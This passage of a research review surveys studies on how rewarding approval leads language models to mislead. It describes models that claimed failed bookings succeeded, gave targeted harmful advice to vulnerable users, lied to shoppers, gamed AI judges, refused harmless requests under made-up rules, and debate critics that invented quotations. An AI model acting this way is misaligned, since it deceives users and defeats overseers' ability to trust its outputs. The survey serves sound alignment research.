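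The dispute bears mainly on what caused the result. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators did become worse at spotting wrong answers, and nothing in the re-examination contradicts that measurement. But on the reading task, the result comes from a model that usually couldn't find the right answer and a judge that couldn't recognise it, so the model could learn little except how to argue more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues made it possible for the model to find the right answer and for the judge to recognise it, the model learned to find it much more often.

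Both problems occur outside the laboratory. People ask models questions that are too hard for the models, and they often approve answers they can't check. The reading experiments can't show whether either problem alone would be enough, because Wen and colleagues' set-up had both and Chandna and colleagues fixed both together. Two further runs would test the problems separately, one giving the full story only to the policy and the other giving it only to the judge.

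The shortened stories also make it harder to say that the model lied, because it can't lie about the contents of a passage it hasn't read. Its invented quotations were closer to bluffing. Wen and colleagues tried to detect deception in the programming model with a classifier trained on its internal activity. A similar classifier had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but this one did little better than chance. The programming model may not have represented its faulty programs as faulty, or the classifier may have looked for the wrong thing.

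### Users who reward bad advice

Chandna and colleagues don't doubt that rewarding approval can encourage models to mislead. Carroll had already helped lead an experiment that found this with simulated users, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). It studied chatbot users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These differ from paid annotators' ratings because the model often knows something about the person who will rate its reply.

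Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and scored its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations from the latest version of the model, then used the best- and worst-rated ones as good and bad examples to update it with a method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). They call this reinforcement learning. KTO on its own learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, but the repeated cycle of attempts, scores and updates fits the term.

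In one of the four settings, a user asks the model for a booking, and the booking system returns an error that only the model can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they were told about the error, and the model learned to hide it. In one conversation, a user wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The trained model received an error message that the reservation system was unavailable, along with an instruction not to give false information. It congratulated the user on a successful booking for Friday 13 September at 7.30 pm.

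This is stronger evidence than the reading task that a model can learn to mislead when it has been given the truth. The reward depended on a user who couldn't check the booking until later. The result doesn't prove that the model was keeping track of the error when it replied, but the error message was short and came right before the answer.

In the other settings, users asked about personal problems, risky decisions and politics. The model learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who wanted encouragement, to play down the dangers of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed them.

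The simulated users made this easy because, in the main experiments, all of them rewarded bad behaviour. In the setting with risky decisions, users who made the harmful choice always enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. One simulated user skipped medication after an organ transplant on the trained model's advice. A real user who did that might feel free for a day but wouldn't keep giving the chatbot good ratings.

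They therefore tested what happens when few users reward bad advice. In conversations about personal problems, they made only 2% of users vulnerable and had the rest give sensible ratings. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

The model could target vulnerable users only because it could tell them apart from the others. If it had treated all users alike, encouraging them to take heroin would have pleased two in a hundred and displeased the rest, so training would have discouraged it. But each conversation began with background that made the vulnerable users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so the model could learn one response for them and another for everyone else. A sensible majority of raters therefore doesn't protect a minority that the model can recognise. The targeting also appeared when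 the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so some other consistent difference was enough.

The bad advice is hard to detect because it is targeted at vulnerable users. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which don't include the cues that trigger the bad advice. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, the model's scores on these tests improved, but its behaviour towards vulnerable users changed little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

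Filtering the training data worked better but had a side effect. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to avoid mentioning the error in a subtler way, by talking users out of booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

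Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to reason in private before replying. The model had been trained without written reasoning, on a population in which 10% of users were vulnerable. When it gave harmful advice, its reasoning almost always included an argument that the advice was good for the user. Sometimes the reasoning included an explicit plan to manipulate users for their own benefit. It almost never led the model to abandon the harmful reply.

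The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who justify what they already want to do. Training never rewarded the reasoning itself, so the reward can't have directly taught the model to disguise its motives there. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of intent, even though the model explicitly discusses manipulation in them.

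Most of these conversations had only one or two replies from the model. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding it over up to ten steps, which would have given it more chances to steer the user. Harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, but the training was unstable. They conclude that their method didn't optimise well enough over long conversations, so the result isn't evidence that longer horizons are safe.

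### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

Williams and colleagues did not study real users, but OpenAI has trained a model on real users' ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a combination of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published earlier the same week, attributed the problem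 to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release also relied partly on approval. A small group of users tried the new model, and the company looked at their ratings, their preferences between responses and how much they used it. The results were good. But if training has taught a model to win approval, a test that measures approval will make the model look better, whether or not its advice has improved. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

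This is the clearest case involving a widely used product, but it is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and didn't report results for a version trained without the new ratings. It described its explanation as an early assessment. Its account is about agreement and flattery, and gives no figures for how often the model made false claims.

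### A shop assistant that knows the answer

OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish a model that has lost track of the truth from one that has stopped reporting it. Liang and colleagues, whose measure of indifference to truth appeared earlier, tested for this difference in a simulated shop. An AI assistant has a table of each product's features, but the customer sees only the price. The customer wants a particular feature, and the researchers control what the assistant knows about whether the cheapest product has it.

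They took models they had trained for an earlier study and compared them before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information shows | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
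| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant usually said the product had the feature, whatever it knew. Training increased these claims most when the information was missing, a difference Liang and colleagues emphasise, but the increase was almost as large when the table plainly showed that the product lacked the feature. The assistant therefore didn't need to be missing the information, since it was enough that the customer couldn't see the table.

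Training changed the model's beliefs, as estimated from multiple-choice questions, much less than it changed what the model told customers. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, which means the model's claims had become less connected to its beliefs. So the model was saying what customers wanted to hear. It hadn't mainly become confused about the products, nor had it started lying systematically.

This comes closer than Wen and colleagues' reading task to showing that a model misleads knowingly. But it shares the Old Bailey tests' weakness of relying on direct questions to establish what the model knows. In these tests, Liang and colleagues also compared the models only before and after RLHF. A model trained for the same time on accuracy would have shown how much of the change came from rewarding satisfaction.

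Customers were happier with the trained assistant, and more than 80% of its responses received the highest satisfaction rating. But paltering, which means making true statements that leave a false impression, became more harmful as well as more common. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of the customer's eventual choice, and the loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. This estimate is less reliable than the figures in the table because it depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as paltering. The people they asked to identify such language agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

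The effects were also much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 other scenarios, covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, each type of misleading language increased by roughly 8–10%. The shop was designed so that honesty would often disappoint the customer, and most conversations don't have such a sharp conflict between honesty and pleasing the user.

### Friendliness without a reward

Rewarding approval might also make models less accurate indirectly, by making them friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of friendliness alone, without reinforcement learning. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, including Llama models and GPT-4o, to imitate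 the rewrites. No judge scored the models' own attempts, so training could not reward false answers for winning more approval.

The warm models still made more mistakes. On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the chance of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. (The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

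The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example in which a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and adds that they think he did. The original model corrects this. The warm model invites the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and claims that declassified American documents support the idea.

Any additional training might make a model less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so the damage probably didn't come from the conversations or from fine-tuning in general. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o because its cold version became unstable and needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller updates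 at each step.

The warm models had not simply become less capable. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, and all five kept their scores in mathematics. They also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, to 6.99 points. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

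Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the connection from human writing, in which people often soften or avoid unwelcome facts to be kind. The connection gives RLHF a second way to increase falsehood. If raters like friendly answers, training on their ratings could make a model friendlier and therefore less accurate, even if no rater preferred a false answer to a true one. It also complicates the explanation of the GPT-4o update, since it was partly intended to improve the model's personality. The warmth experiment can't show how much of the update's sycophancy came from the change in style and how much from the users' ratings.

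## Training against an AI judge, with and without an opposing critic

Human evaluators like those in Wen and colleagues' study are too slow and expensive for most training, so another language model often judges instead. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, suggests that developers may come to use each generation of models to judge the next. The judge would then usually be weaker than the model being trained.

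A judge that can solve a problem can check an answer against its own, but one that can't has to rely on signs that usually accompany a right answer, such as a familiar method, tidy steps and a confident conclusion. Training makes these signs less reliable, because a policy can learn to produce them whether or not its answer is right. In the earlier arithmetic, *b*, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, rises towards *a*, the rate for right ones. A weak judge may still be good enough when answers are easier to check than to find, as with a completed sudoku, but that isn't the case for much of mathematics, programming and advice.

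### Errors that get more convincing

Even a capable model can behave like a weak judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the model accepted 93.8% of its answers to new problems, up from 71.6%. Only 20.2% of those answers were right, compared with 20.9% at the start.

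Accuracy was so low because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, so that it would often be wrong. When the same model worked through the problems as a judge, it solved 93% of them. So the judge could catch most of these mistakes, but it didn't use that ability when it was shown an answer.

Zhou derives a limit on how far a judge's verdicts can drift from the truth. If *p* is the policy's accuracy, then

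acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − p)b − p(1 − a) ≤ 1 − p

Here (1 − p)b is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and p(1 − a) is the share that are right but rejected. The limit holds for any judge, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. The experiments show how close training comes to this limit.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
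|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

A model that is usually right gives its judge few wrong answers to accept, so its gap is small even if the judge is unreliable. In the run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. A reasoning model working on problems at the edge of its ability would be closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

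Zhou also ran the comparison that the shop experiment lacked, using the same training method but rewarding correct answers. The judge's acceptance rate stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from training in general. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

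The wrong answers had become more convincing. On a smaller test set, the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from afterwards. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. They also fooled models from other companies. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 44% to 55%. Using the panel as the reward raised its acceptance further, to 73%. A larger judge not used in training then accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

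Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer. A judge told only to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer had biased the judge towards it. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This removed the incentive to bluff, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

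Part of the improvement may come from the judge having more room to think. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256.

The larger difficulty is that the remedy needs a judge that can do the task. If the judge works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This guarantee is strong if the judge is right 93% of the time but weak if it is right only 40% of the time. In a programming test, Zhou let judges pick their favourite of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with the results of running the code. Having the judge commit first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion.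 A judge that accepts only its own answers would also penalise a stronger policy for being right where the judge is wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, which essays and advice don't have.

### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to fool on open-ended requests. Their "gold standard" was gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model, which scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, some directly and others by first writing out reasoning that imitated gpt-oss-120b's. They then used the small judges' scores as the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and used gpt-oss-120b to evaluate the results.

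The judges that didn't reason all failed. Most policies eventually got close to a perfect 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their scores from gpt-oss rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the decline, but even one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy didn't prevent it either, and nor did a list of criteria that gpt-oss wrote for each request.

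With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. When Liu and colleagues read the Llama-based policy's output, they found that it had begun to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited a made-up rule against the request and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected followed this pattern. Gpt-oss still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions to warn about it.

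The same policy scored 89.6% for creative writing on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares models' responses. That was ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but the policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general requests. Another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. The invented rule is a fabrication in the sense used for the Old Bailey trials, but here the false claim is about what the judge should reward, and it misled two much stronger models.

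Testing the judges on ordinary responses would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored about 88, or 90 with the list of criteria, and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored about 86. Yet gpt-oss came to rate the policy trained by the 14-billion-parameter judge lower and the one trained by the smaller judge higher. Such tests leave out the unusual responses that training eventually produces.

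The reasoning judges succeeded only if they had copied gpt-oss's reasoning. Those that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone led to the same decline as judges without reasoning. Judges whose reasoning averaged 982 tokens also produced higher-scoring policies than those that averaged 43 or 200. One plausible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate gpt-oss's reasoning also learns its mistakes, so both overrate the same answers. The rising scores would then reflect how well the small judges had imitated gpt-oss.

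### The argument for an opponent

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an alternative to improving the judge. Two models argue in front of a judge, and the one the judge believes gets the reward. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. For example, a house buyer who hears that a surveyor passed the cellar in March has no reason to doubt it until an opposing debater who has read the seller's file points out that the file contains no survey.

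If that is right, a critic lowers *b* and leaves *a* roughly unchanged. In the earlier example, where *b* was 0.5, each unit of accuracy was worth 0.3 and each unit of convincingness 0.5. If a critic lowers *b* to 0.2, each unit of accuracy is worth 0.6, which is more than a unit of convincingness.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody replies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters to win made judges 4 percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to win made no difference. But judges did almost as well when they read two opposing arguments written independently. Much of the benefit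 may therefore come from hearing both sides, and little from refutation.

One objection to debate is that debaters are also rewarded for persuading the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that models may learn to put persuasiveness before truth and that debate requires a capable judge. It proposes that models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. Evidence is mixed on whether honesty gives debaters an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models were more persuasive when they defended positions they held, but their arguments against those positions received higher ratings for quality. The questions were matters of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether the truth had an advantage.

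### Training a solver and a critic together

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with full reinforcement learning. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The problems were competition mathematics at about the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them. The policy's solve rate started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

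One model played both solver and critic. The solver reasoned privately and then wrote out a solution, and the critic read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers asked the judge eight times and averaged the votes, so if six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic gains only when the solver loses. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what was happening, not to train the model.

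They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. Suppose the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.61. Now suppose the wrong answers become more convincing and the judge accepts 27 of the 30. The share of all answers it accepts rises from 72% to 90%, but the MCC falls to zero because the judge now accepts right and wrong answers at the same 90% rate. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training.

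Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checking against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training against checked answers. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than these two points. Someone training a model to write research proposals has no answer key, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and a method that declines after its peak is dangerous to use.

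The figures come from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with checked answers. The researchers calculate a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. For the runs with a critic, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Smaller updates alone might delay reward hacking, and a judge-only run at the lower rate would show by how much.

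Without a critic, the solver used crude tricks, inserting commentary that imitated the judge or an opponent, adopting an authoritative tone and declaring some problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this imitation. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver stopped imitating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

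Simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell more quickly.

When the reward came from checked answers, the model did noticeably better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. Tricks for convincing the judge would therefore carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do, which helps explain why reward hacking is so persistent.

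### What the critic learned

The main prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. As with the Old Bailey prosecutor, whose prompt asked for honesty, the reward influenced the critic's behavior more than the instruction did.

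Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. They point out that the critic has an advantage because it speaks second and can tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance, although the critic became more aggressive at 150. But a critic with 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless something restricts the players.

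They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve anything itself. The critic then mainly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Even so, the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate with this critic than with none. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy further, nearly to that of the standard judge with a critic and no reply. The solver shouted back in capital letters, but after the two had traded accusations, the judge focused more on the mathematics.

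In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction, and its peak accuracy was close to normal. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead in training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

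When the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge as well, it made up arithmetic errors, and training never corrected this. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy rose to about the same peak. The critic earned a reward by lying, whereas the solver lost its reward if it lied.

In a more direct test of debate's premise, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So it could often recognise a wrong answer without being able to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them. The critic's job was harder than in an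 ordinary debate because it also had to defend right answers, but it should still have learned faster if the truth had a large natural advantage with this judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept the critic's dishonesty because, after training, they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. This reasoning holds if bluffing stays within the critic's role. But the same network plays both solver and critic, and in the courtroom experiment, fabrication learned in Old Bailey trials spread to selling houses and giving nutrition advice. Counting the trained solver's fabrications in tasks unrelated to debate would show whether the same happened here.

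Debate also depends on both players wanting to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that two models with aims of their own could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore see debate more as a way to train models that aren't yet so badly misaligned than as a check on models that already are.

### When a critic helps

According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had mixed results. It used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and an easier set of mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point to the easier problems as an explanation. The model could solve most of them before training, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The word limits could matter as much, since Kenton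 and colleagues' own critic also dominated the game until the limits were in place.

In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a solver can improve even as its judge gets worse, because training favours right answers as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, for example, training still favours the right ones. The training signal would disappear only if the critic persuaded the judge to reject every answer.

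Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated debate training without changing any model. They sampled many answers and critiques and selected the ones that did best with the judge, according to Kenton and colleagues. Adding a critic made the selected answers more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques added little. That suggests an ordinary, untrained critic might be enough. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, however, a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than having none. Selection can only choose from what a model already writes, whereas training can teach the model tricks that are new to a fixed critic, which may explain the difference.

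Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They did not train the critic. Kenton's critic gained only when the solver lost, but theirs could also win by agreeing with a right solution. The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than in consultancy, without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones.

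In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20b, verified solutions itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and otherwise summarised what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a bluffing critic can exploit a judge that accepts criticism without checking it.

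Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from later replies. Kenton and colleagues also saw no gain from a reply when the judge was at full strength. Replies seem to matter mainly when the judge can't check the dispute itself.

People may be better suited than models to judging debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology. The judges chose between two statements both before and after reading the debate.

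| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

A single advocate didn't help people, who were right 51.3% of the time before and 48.8% after. With a debate, accuracy rose from about 41% to 58%, but that gain is less impressive because the group began below the 50% that guessing would produce. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing either. Debate helped more when Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, giving more weight to the confident ones. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards.

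The models' results are harder to compare with the people's because most of the models probably had many of the facts already, so a debate could add little and could make their answers worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The drop in accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the drop for Gemma, the smallest judge in the table, is too large to be. A small model whose answers are mostly right before a debate but no better than guesses afterward is a poor source of reward, and cheap judges for training are often small models.

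Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, after giving some judges correct background beliefs and others false ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the idea that lies are easier to refute than to defend. The evidence is weak because judges with false beliefs may have held them more firmly than judges with correct beliefs held theirs, and the pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

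## Whether longer reasoning corrects a wrong answer or defends it

A reasoning model can question its own answer before giving it. If this works, longer reasoning should leave fewer wrong answers for a listener or judge to believe. But longer reasoning also gives the model more room to collect arguments for a mistake it made at the start. Its final explanation could then be convincing even if the model was never rewarded for convincing people.

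### Mistakes that survive doubt

The most detailed evidence comes from visual puzzles. For *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) created 125 kinds of puzzle modelled on CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from programs. Some involve identifying which objects stand behind another, and others involve mentally folding a sheet of paper or sliding cars out of the way. The model sees screenshots of a web page, clicks and drags, and presses a button to submit its answer. Three team members who hadn't helped build the puzzles solved 94.1% of them. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%, and Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, solved 32.0%.

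To see what goes wrong, Ding and colleagues collected all 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B on one version of each puzzle. Anyone can read these models' full chains of thought. The median failed attempt contained about 11,600 tokens of reasoning over six steps. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each attempt with the correct solution and identified the wrong belief that had decided the outcome. One of the researchers checked its labels for 50 attempts and agreed with 92% of them.

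In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. By then the median attempt had produced only 18% of its reasoning, so most of what followed built on the mistake.

| How far the reasoning got | Failed attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the wrong belief | 262 | 89.4% |
| Worked out the correct solution | 58 | 19.8% |
| Gave up the wrong belief | 22 | 7.5% |
| Ended with the correct belief | 19 | 6.5% |

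The first row uses a loose standard, because it includes attempts that only mentioned the right alternative as an untested option. The second row counts only attempts in which the model stated all or most of the correct solution as its own conclusion and supported it with an observation or a calculation. In 36 of those 58 attempts, the model then went back to its original mistake.

One puzzle shows toys on a chequered floor and asks for the three that stand directly behind a red cylinder. A purple ball rests on top of the cylinder, but Qwen3.8-Max took it for another toy on the floor behind. It therefore counted four toys instead of three, and worked out that the count would be right if the ball were on top. It rejected that solution, writing, "I recall in these toy CAPTCHAS, stacking doesn't happen," though nothing on the screen supported this. The model selected the ball and failed the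 puzzle.

Ding and colleagues found appeals to imaginary experience like this in 66% of the failed attempts. In 74%, the model reported a detail that wasn't in the screenshot. In a maze puzzle, for example, Qwen3.8-Max described an open path to a gem that was behind an unbroken wall, then described the same path again after looking at a new screenshot. In 55%, the model submitted an answer it was unsure of in case it got feedback or a second chance.

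They conclude that long reasoning defends a wrong belief instead of checking it. Invented observations appeared in 86% of the attempts that worked out the right solution and rejected it, but in 55% of those that never questioned the mistake. The rate also rose from 58% in the shortest quarter of attempts to 85% in the longest.

Length alone could explain much of this. An attempt counted if it contained at least one invented observation, which is more likely in a longer text. If every stretch of reasoning were equally likely to contain an invention, the longest attempts would need to be only about 2.2 times as long as the shortest to produce that rise. Many of the inventions may also be repeated errors. Ding and colleagues report that the most common kind is a second look that repeats the first misreading. A model that misreads a picture once is likely to misread it again, whether or not it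 is defending a belief.

### The attempts that succeeded

The 7.5% figure leaves out successful attempts, including any in which reasoning corrected an early mistake in time for the model to solve the puzzle. As expected from such a sample, nearly all the switches to the correct belief came after the screen showed that the puzzle was lost.

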